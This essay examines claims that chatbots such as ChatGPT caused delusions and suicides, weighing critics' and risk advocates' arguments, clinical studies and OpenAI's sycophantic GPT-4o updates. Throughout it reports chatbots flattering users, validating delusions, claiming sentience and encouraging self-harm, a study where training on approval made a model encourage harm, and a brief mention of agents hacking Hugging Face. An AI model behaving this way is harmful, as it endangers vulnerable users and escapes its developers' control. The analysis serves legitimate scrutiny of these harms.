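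Bender thinks the usual way of talking about AI is harmful as well as wrong. She told KQED that when people describe a computer system as acting of its own accord, they leave out the humans involved and make the system sound "cooler" than it is. A guide she wrote with Nanna Inie, excerpted in onfocus' *Buttondown on How to talk about AI*, recommends describing algorithms as "tools (or products) that people use". Yudkowsky's claim that ChatGPT talked a man into insanity would then become a claim about a company that could be sued, roughly that OpenAI offered Taylor a program whose output assured him that a woman who did not exist could hear him.

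OpenAI uses the same kind of language. It said it had trained its models to shift to "empathic" language. Muldowney and Bender answered that empathy happens between people, and that a chatbot, which they prefer to call a "synthetic text extruding machine", cannot have any.

But the rewritten sentence, "OpenAI's program produced this text", identifies who is answerable without explaining why the program produced it despite OpenAI's own written rules against it. An engineer trying to prevent the next case needs that explanation, whatever verbs it uses. Yudkowsky's "knew" is an attempt at one, though it may be a bad one.

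### Stephen Marche and the death of Pierre

No risk advocate took part in the sharpest exchange about whether a death proves anything about AI's power. On 27 August 2025, The New York Times published a review of three AI books by Stephen Marche, who had written a murder mystery with the help of three AI programs. One of the books was *The AI Con*, and another, which he hated, was by Yudkowsky and Soares. *A.I. Primers* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes him comparing that book to a Scientology manual and complaining of the "grandeur and emptiness" of claims about AI.

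Marche approved of *The AI Con*'s attacks on Silicon Valley's exaggerations but thought Bender and Hanna underrated the technology. He cited their own book's discussion of Pierre, the Belgian who died after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. "No merely mechanical object has ever talked somebody into suicide before," he wrote, calling this evidence of "an extraordinary new power".

Muldowney and Bender asked whether that was supposed to be a good thing. Bender posted that the newspaper was criticising her for not being impressed by a technology because it leads to people's deaths. Hanna wrote that by this standard, student loans were an incredible innovation.

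Bender's replies miss Marche's point, because he had not said the power was good. Hanna's joke is the better argument. Debt can also drive people to despair, and nobody concludes from this that loan agreements have a mysterious new ability. A death may show that something affected a person terribly, but it is weak evidence of how sophisticated that thing was. The character Pierre talked to shared its name with ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist and impressed enough people to alarm its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum.

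Marche could answer that a chatbot, unlike a loan, talks, and that six weeks of jealous, improvised conversation is new. That seems right, but then what is new is the conversation, and we would have the same evidence of it if Pierre had lived. Marche also treats it as settled that the chatbot talked Pierre into suicide, but the public evidence is his widow's belief and the messages she shared.

### Boosters and doomers

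Bender and Hanna most often accuse risk advocates of treating harm as proof of power, which they call hype. The accusation goes back to their Scientific American essay. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders had signed a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI", and Sam Altman had told Congress that the technology could go "quite wrong". Hanna and Bender argued that companies used such talk to point regulators at imaginary scenarios, when AI tools were already contributing to wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care.

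In 2025 Bender told KQED that boosters, who expect AI to solve all our problems, and doomers, who expect it to kill us all, are "two sides of the same coin". Both hold that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and they differ only about the outcome. Anyone who says that a system could kill everybody is still saying that it is very powerful. Bender doesn't accept even that AI is real, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, either existing or near-future.

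This criticism has some force against the executives of 2023, who were warning about a product while selling it. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, because they do not think superintelligence is inevitable, and their book's title begins with "If". Hanna told KQED that the doomers are not against building AI. As an example, she said that *AI 2027*'s lead author works at OpenAI, though the scenario has an ending in which everyone dies. But that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 and become one of its critics.

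The chatbot cases are also odd material for hype, since publicizing them means telling people that OpenAI could not stop its own product from flattering users into delusion. The charge of hype does fit the weaker argument about persuasion. Yudkowsky's remark that Geoff Lewis's breakdown was a small piece of bad news about ChatGPT's power is fairly close to what Marche wrote about Pierre. The charge may also fit the word "alien", which makes a text predictor sound much grander than "badly tuned" would.

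Bender and Hanna (2026) return to the subject in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, where they play and heckle clips from a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in spring 2026 on the existential threat of AI. Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, points out that people who discuss nuclear weapons never treat the bombs as agents, because everyone knows that humans build them and decide how to use them. She thinks the panel attributed all the agency to an imaginary future being and ignored the people who build AI and make money from it. But the dispute is over whether AI can act in ways that people didn't plan, and the comparison fails there because bombs can't.

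This is a complaint about existential-risk talk in general. Nobody in the episode discusses the delusion cases or the suicides. The closest they come is a clip of the AI researcher David Krueger, who tells Sanders that losing control of AI is not about chatbots. He means agents, systems that act on their own. Maréchal jokes that the goalposts have moved. Bender says that an agent is a text extruding machine connected to other software, and Hanna adds that chatbots are still a big part of it. These replies are awkward for them because, if the same kind of model is inside both, its behaviour as a chatbot is some evidence of how it will behave as an agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on that link.

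Bender also says in the episode that artificial superintelligence is never going to happen. She and Hanna have a poor record of judging what AI can do. In a 2023 essay, they said that language models cannot reason. *“The AI Con” Con*, a hostile review of their book, says that its picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but has not been updated since. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In an August 2026 episode listing for *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna include an article accusing OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematical breakthroughs. That complaint may be a good one, but it assumes that the company's AI is more capable than a Magic 8 Ball.

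Still, the argument about products doesn't depend on the chatbot being stupid, because a capable product has a manufacturer too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the podcast said that OpenAI's products had caused a "cyber incident". That can be true even if, as the Wall Street Journal headline it cites put it, "rogue" models carried out a hack.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject most talk of superintelligence, but they don't call AI a con. They describe it as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They think it may change almost everything, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it as they work out how to use it. They published this view in April 2025, before the delusion cases became widely known, and were not writing about them. Someone who applied it to those cases would probably expect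 testing, recalls and lawsuits to make chatbots safer, roughly as they did with cars. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept that about chatbots, but not about AI much smarter than people.

### The answer that only behaviour matters

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply to the objection that there is nobody inside a chatbot by saying that their argument does not require anybody to be there. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of pocket calculators and chess programs, which succeed at arithmetic and chess without the conscious experience of a mathematician or a grandmaster. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from the same source, makes a similar point about submarines, which move through water without swimming as an animal does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept there that a superintelligence would need to be extremely good at modelling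 itself, but they guess that human-style consciousness is only one way to do that. If Anyone Builds It also says that John, the man in its example who flatters his fragile friends, is unfit for power "regardless of the exact reason" he behaves that way.

This answers the complaint about empathy and much of the complaint about understanding, provided that "knows better" means only that the model can tell harmful text from harmless text. Bender could object that sorting text is not the same as understanding it, and she may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only the sorting. Software can do some of it. OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Raine's messages, and *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

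The flags may help Bender's side more, however. If OpenAI had software that could recognise the danger, and did not make the chatbot stop when it did, then we don't need a theory of inner drives to explain why the conversation carried on. The product lacked a safeguard, and a regulator would know how to address that. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that adding the safeguard leaves the model unchanged, so it could still write the same text whenever the software missed the danger. They may well be right, but a family suing OpenAI does not have to settle that question.

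The answer from behaviour does not help decide who is responsible. Muldowney and Bender hold OpenAI fully responsible, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI did not choose the behaviour. Both can be true. The owner of a dog that bites a child may have to pay even if he never wanted it to bite, and strict product liability does not depend on what the manufacturer wanted. A company that releases something it cannot control to hundreds of millions of people is arguably more to blame than one that made an ordinary mistake. Bender and Hanna's podcast listed Florida's suit against OpenAI as a "palate cleanser" in July 2026.

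The phrase "design choices" can mean the choice to release a chatbot of this kind, or the choice of how it would treat someone like Raine. OpenAI clearly made the first choice, but whether it made anything close to the second depends on what it knew when it released GPT-4o.

Bender has a point about how an audience will hear "the machine knew better". A jury that heard about alien drives might feel sorry for OpenAI. Soares told The Guardian that ChatGPT's makers had not meant it to treat a teenager that way. He meant this as a reason to stop them, but OpenAI's lawyers could use the same statement in its defense.

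The critics also have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument does not require. Muldowney and Bender call the technology lethal and want OpenAI held accountable for the harm it is doing.

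## Whether the chatbots caused the harm, and how often

Sceptics question whether chatbots cause the delusions and deaths that families and journalists blame on them. Some think the users were already ill. Others think nobody understands suicide well enough to say whether a chatbot caused it.

### The causal sceptics

In a June 2025 essay discussed on frontpage, the internet culture writer Katherine Dee said that blaming AI first, as Yudkowsky had, was "kind of lazy". She looked instead for an explanation in people's long history with new media. She later told psychfox, in *Frictionless Tech Faster Mental Breakdowns*, that the users reminded her of someone with low media literacy seeing a barrage of TikToks for the first time, because they didn't understand that a language model can be wrong.

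Delusions borrow from whatever technology is around. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1919 account of a delusion about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Later patients thought their televisions were speaking to them. No television was addressing those patients, but ChatGPT really did tell Eugene Torres that he was waking up from a false world. Adrian Preda, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Irvine, says in WSJ's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* that chatbots "simulate human relationships".

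The technology blogger John Gruber made a narrower objection the day Kashmir Hill's article about Torres appeared. In her opening sentence, Hill cited Torres as saying that ChatGPT had distorted his sense of reality. Gruber (2025) agreed that the chatbot had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. Torres was already taking sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine, and he brought up the simulation theory himself. Gruber thought the article had "Reefer Madness vibes", after the 1936 film that exaggerated the dangers of cannabis. Pirate Wires' *ChatGPT Induced Psychosis Isn't Real Sorry* (2025) mocked the whole genre as stories in which a "not-insane person" asks a chatbot about blood offerings to Molech and then goes insane.

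Gruber's strongest point is Torres's ketamine use, because ketamine can cause something like psychosis by itself. But ChatGPT told Torres to take more of it, so ChatGPT contributed to any harm the ketamine did. The other points are weaker, because millions of people take pills for sleep or anxiety without losing touch with reality, and many sane people wonder whether the world is a simulation.

If we separate feeding from causing, as Gruber does, a chatbot might have done one of three things. It might have caused a breakdown that the person would not otherwise have had. It might have worsened one already under way. Or it might only have failed to help, by carrying on a conversation that a sensible friend would have ended. Evidence that someone was vulnerable does not rule out the chatbot as the cause. As one commenter on frontpage pointed out, many people predisposed to psychosis might never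 have an episode if nothing set one off.

The causes of suicide are even harder to untangle. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* describes psychiatrists who lost patients without warning, and cites a review which found that about half of people who killed themselves had denied any intention of doing so in the week or month before. It argues that a lawsuit blaming a chatbot assumes the person would have stopped feeling hopeless if the chatbot had written something else, and that nobody has evidence for this. It accepts, however, that a chatbot can make things worse for someone in crisis by validating how helpless they feel.

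This seems a fair criticism of confident headlines, but it doesn't rule out that chatbots contributed. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer either, but they know that smoking contributes to it. The psychiatrists' patients had also told them nothing, whereas Adam Raine told ChatGPT a great deal, in writing, for months. And if we know so little about why people kill themselves, OpenAI can't be confident that its chatbot made no difference.

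### What doctors have reported

The most informative published case is Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional described by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025). (Joseph Pierre, the lead author, has no connection with the Belgian man known as Pierre.) She had no history of psychosis or mania, and the psychiatrists reviewed her chat logs. She had worked with language models and had a firm understanding of them, so Dee's explanation does not fit her well.

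Ms. A began using GPT-4o when being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night she pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with her brother. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week.

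There are several other possible causes. Ms. A was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder, she had hardly slept, and she described herself as prone to magical thinking. OpenAI listed these factors in its reply to the Wall Street Journal.

Three months later she relapsed. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while traveling. She was still talking to ChatGPT a lot, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that the relapse supports the idea that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. They still conclude from the earlier logs that the chatbot clearly helped her first delusions form.

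The relapse is weak evidence about the chatbot's role. She became ill again when she was taking the stimulant and losing sleep, even though most of the chatbot's encouragement was absent this time. But she had also stopped the drug that was probably keeping her well, and a second episode may need less of a trigger than a first.

Other doctors have described patients for whom the chatbot was at most one cause among several. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient whose doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause, but thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old already diagnosed with psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His medication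 was not working well, and the chatbot may have been one reason, but withdrawing from people is also a symptom of the illness. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with a log of thousands of messages in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so her doctors also had to look for a physical illness.

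Many clinicians think the effect is real. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times about their experiences with patients who used chatbots, and that these were overwhelmingly negative. But clinicians with a troubling story are more likely to talk to a reporter. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions, but can't establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis.

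### Chat logs and health records

Chat logs are the best evidence of what the chatbots wrote. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. Many of these people came from a support group. The researchers used a language model to label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. They classed more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, though their definition was broad enough to include summarising what the user had just said. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

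They also found 69 messages in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 per cent of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10 per cent. When users wrote about violence towards other people, the chatbots discouraged it only about 17 per cent of the time.

Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write and receive them. Moore and colleagues say they found only correlations. They also left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from their study how often chatbots behave the same way with people who stay well.

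Health records give a better idea of who became ill. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned AI and were about patients diagnosed with psychosis. They judged from the notes that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

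The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients whose psychosis it had worsened. It was the object of the delusions in six, and a catalyst in only three, bringing on symptoms in people who had been healthy. This is the closest we have to a measure of how often chatbots worsen psychosis rather than cause it, and worsening was six times as common. However, the numbers are small, and nobody has validated the categories clinically.

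Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users. This weakens the reply that the patients were already ill, because the illness had only just appeared in most of them, and some might have had a milder episode, or none, if someone had talked them down early. Doctors may also ask more questions about recent habits when a patient first becomes psychotic, which could explain some of the difference.

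Of the 28 cases, 24 appear in notes written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that the timing coincides with the model's known sycophancy, but that their study design can't show causation. ChatGPT was also gaining users rapidly at the time, which would produce a similar pattern.

In an earlier Danish study, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients. They found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, 11 of them involving delusions. Østergaard, who had predicted chatbot-induced delusions in 2023, thinks there are many more such cases, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He may well be right, because doctors did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. But even if more cases were found, we would still not know what would have happened to these patients without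 a chatbot.

### How a chatbot could make delusions worse

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a feedback loop. A user voices a suspicion, and a chatbot that has learned to please people validates it. The user becomes more certain and restates the suspicion more strongly. Because the chatbot's replies build on the conversation so far, its next reply goes further still. Meanwhile, the user may be spending less time with people who would disagree. The title refers to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

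To test the idea, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both user and chatbot in 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. They told the simulated user how paranoid to be and gave the simulated chatbot one of six attitudes, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, paranoia in either the user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other. The loop can therefore occur between two copies of a language model, but the simulations don't establish whether it occurs between a model and a person, because a model playing a paranoid person may be just as agreeable as the one playing the chatbot.

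The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a similar loop involving sleep in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. People who have just come to believe they are the Messiah are too excited to sleep, and lack of sleep muddles their thinking and makes them more delusional. If this is right, sceptics are too quick to treat lost sleep as a rival explanation. Ms. A's job kept her awake the first night, but she spent the next night talking to ChatGPT.

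Alexander notes that in *folie à deux*, separating the second person from the first usually cures the second. Allan Brooks's recovery after he consulted Gemini looks rather similar.

### How often it happens

Alexander also tried to count cases. He asked his readers to take a survey without telling them what it was about, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among people close to them, which he defined as themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. He assumed that this came to about 150 people each:

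4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit. In 19, the friend already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories, and 16 had merely picked up strange ideas. Only six had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic. Those six were a tenth of the 60, so Alexander divided his estimate by ten and got 1 in 100,000 people a year.

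To check the method, he asked how many people close to his readers were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers were close to the true rates. This is a good test of whether 150 is a sensible number, but it doesn't do much to test whether people notice psychosis, because delusions are easier to hide from co-workers than a name is. The stricter estimate is especially shaky because it depends on six people whose friends did not mention any earlier trouble, and by chance that number could easily have been three or twelve. Astral Codex Ten offers the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

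The much larger figure of 560,000 people a week is based on an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied this by the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had claimed, and described the result as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, which OpenAI had not measured.

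OpenAI had not measured harm either. It looked for signs of illness in conversations, and someone who was manic before opening the app would show them too. The same person can also be counted in many different weeks, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the number of people affected in a year. Because these signs are rare, even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false flags a week. Moore and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Their labelling model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and they could confirm only 82. But OpenAI's figure may also miss people whom ChatGPT did harm. Brooks calmly discussed mathematics for much of his three weeks, which might not look like an emergency.

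Even an accurate count would have to be compared with how common psychosis is anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a lifetime rate of 3 per cent, at which 24 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have a psychotic episode at some point. If about one in 40 of those people showed signs in a given week, that would produce OpenAI's number even if ChatGPT had harmed no one.

Spread over 60 years of adult life, the same 3 per cent comes to about one new case a year for every 2,000 people. Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 is a fiftieth of that. Even if chatbots had caused every one of those cases, the increase would be very hard to see in national statistics, so the lack of an obvious surge gives sceptics little support. At that rate, there would still be 8,000 cases a year among 800 million users.

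Bergson and colleagues write that their figure, 0.013 per cent of mental health patients, converges with OpenAI's. The comparison seems weak, because their figure covers patients whose doctors noted a harmful use of chatbots over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers possible symptoms among users in general in one week.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of potential suicide planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people. Again, many of them would be in danger even if they didn't use ChatGPT. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, we would expect about 72,000 deaths a year among 800 million people whatever software they used, and many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks. A long list of such deaths is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT raises the suicide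 rate. Showing that would require comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. But the background rate also doesn't show that ChatGPT played no part in a particular death.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The public cases overrepresent harm, because a suicide that a chatbot prevented leads to no lawsuit and seldom reaches the newspapers. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users say chatbots have made them happier and reduced their suicidal thoughts. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness, nearly as many as the 38 who may have come to harm.

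The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a therapy chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. But a waiting list is a weak comparison. The developers also built that chatbot for treatment, and the trial didn't measure how ChatGPT affects someone in a crisis.

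Chatbots may well have prevented some suicides, but there is no good estimate of how many. A user who says a chatbot saved her life and Pierre's widow, who believes one caused her husband's death, both know what happened but have to guess what would have happened without the chatbot. Believing one of them and dismissing the other on principle would be inconsistent.

If chatbots do save lives, companies that make them end every conversation about suicide might cut off people the chatbots were helping. But saving other people's lives would not make the advice that ChatGPT gave Raine any better.

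### What each argument needs

As the example of John shows, Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument does not depend on a chatbot having caused or worsened anyone's illness. But a chatbot's failure to help would not be enough to support the argument, because a model might miss a crisis through incompetence. The chat logs contain active encouragement, which is better evidence.

Causation matters only for the stronger claims, that ChatGPT talked a man into insanity or that AI can already overpower a healthy mind. The evidence for these claims is thin and consists mostly of Alexander's six cases, Vanderbilt's three, and a few survivors such as Brooks, whose diagnosis is disputed.

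Families suing over a death must prove that the chatbot was a cause, but not that it was the only one. In California, they generally need to show only that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, and a defendant usually can't escape liability because the victim was unusually fragile. It may therefore be enough to prove that the chatbot made the person's condition worse, if the worsening contributed to the death. OpenAI's argument that Raine had risk factors long before he used ChatGPT is a good response to the claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal, but a much weaker one to the claim that it made a suicidal boy less likely to survive.

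Failing to help is harder to sue over, because the law rarely requires a bystander to rescue anyone. The families can reply that OpenAI was not a bystander, since it made the product their children were talking to, and that the missing safeguard was the defect. The states' task is easier in one respect, since they may be able to prove their main charge, false claims of safety, without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular person's breakdown or death.

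## Whether the behaviour was unintended or followed from design choices

Even if a chatbot did contribute to a death, its behaviour still needs an explanation. Soares says that ChatGPT's makers neither wanted nor intended that behaviour. Adam Raine's parents blame "deliberate design choices". In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks uses the same phrase about his own breakdown. The two complaints make the charge in nearly identical sentences, so Brooks's adds little independent support.

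A result can be predictable without anyone wanting it, but the two accounts have different implications. If OpenAI could have had a safer chatbot and passed it up because flattery kept people coming back, the cases are mostly evidence about commercial incentives, whereas if it would have ended up with something like this whatever it chose, they are evidence about the limits of its control. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best example to examine because OpenAI explained it publicly and reporters later interviewed people who had worked there.

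### The April update

OpenAI gave its main explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published a week after the release. The scores that steer reinforcement learning combine several reward signals, which might include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The scores therefore depend heavily on how much weight each signal has.

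The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can be enough to do this. With invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total, honesty wins:

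honest: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4

flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If quality counts for only 60 per cent of the score, the honest answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training starts to push the model to flatter, even if nobody decided it should.

The update then did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

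*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the same weeks, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version that won the A/B tests was called HH internally. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, and by then the return rate had become an important measure of success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disliked HH because they thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and its praise was excessive.

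OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI's statement may be true of the formal test results, but it makes the warning sound vaguer than it seems to have been.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. One had jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

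OpenAI's explanation developed over the week. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, blamed a system message with unintended effects, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025). On Tuesday the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its user forum. By Friday it was blaming a combination of changes. All three explanations may be true, but OpenAI seems to have found out what it had made after releasing it, much as Soares describes.

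The decision to release the model is harder to reconcile with his account. Testers whose job was to judge the model's manner had doubts, but OpenAI released it because the usage numbers were good. The company has since said this was the wrong decision. A more cautious company with the same technology could have waited. Testing for sycophancy was also feasible in 2025, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

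### The version OpenAI went back to

HH was in general use for less than a week, so it can't explain most of the well-known cases.

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman had just posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before. So GG was again the default when Brooks, who used the free version of ChatGPT, began his three weeks in May.

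OpenAI had an older version of the model, and its chief executive had said publicly that the newer one flattered too much. The company kept the newer one anyway, for reasons unrelated to people like Brooks. That decision is better evidence for the families than the HH episode, which got most of the attention.

It is less clear what OpenAI knew about the danger at that point. Altman had called the updates annoying, but that did not amount to saying that they could feed a delusion. In March, however, he and other leaders had received a batch of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. By the end of April, the company knew that its chatbot flattered people and that some users were having very strange conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggest that it connected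 the two only gradually. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

Reverting to a version older than GG would not have made ChatGPT safe either. Raine's parents say that he was already confiding suicidal thoughts to it in late 2024, months before GG existed, and that it was validating them. An older version would probably have been milder, and OpenAI could have used one if it had accepted somewhat worse performance at maths.

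### Earlier choices and earlier warnings

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* focuses on decisions made before either update. They allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with features meant to make people depend on it, such as lasting memory and humanlike displays of empathy. They also allege that OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's instructions on suicide on 8 May 2024. Before then, they say, the chatbot had to refuse to discuss self-harm, but the new instructions told it to give users a space to feel "heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

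If these quotations are accurate, ChatGPT kept talking to Raine because OpenAI had instructed it to. But OpenAI also instructed it not to encourage or enable self-harm, and the transcripts appear to show it doing so. OpenAI therefore chose to have the model stay in the conversation, but did not choose much of what the model then wrote. The Raines call the two instructions an unresolvable contradiction. That seems too strong, since crisis line workers routinely do both, staying on the phone without encouraging callers to harm themselves.

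The Raines say the motive was engagement. A kinder explanation is that a flat refusal can leave a desperate person more alone. Only the company's internal documents are likely to show which reason carried more weight. The Raines also point out that their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, after the second change. The timing is suggestive, but a boy who was getting worse might have written more regardless of the instructions.

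There is more support for calling the behaviour "predictable". In 2020 OpenAI was supplying its technology to Replika, an app for making chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some of the answers alarmed her. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back had carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2021 the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra described "sycophants", models that pursue human approval and nothing else, as one way advanced AI might go wrong. OpenAI had also listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid.

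Cotra's warning helps both sides. It makes it harder for OpenAI to claim it was surprised, but it also shows that people who worry about advanced AI predicted this failure from the training method years before newspapers reported it.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure after the scandal. In October 2025, two months after the company had replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering default model, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and the goals he circulated included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return because that shows the product is useful. It often does, but Brooks also returned every day for three weeks while the chatbot was harming him.

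### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. The researchers took a small Meta model that already had safety training and had other language models play the users. The simulated users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process with the new version.

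In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist. They wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or hurting someone, and they rewarded the chatbot for supporting them. It almost always gave sensible advice at first, but after a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

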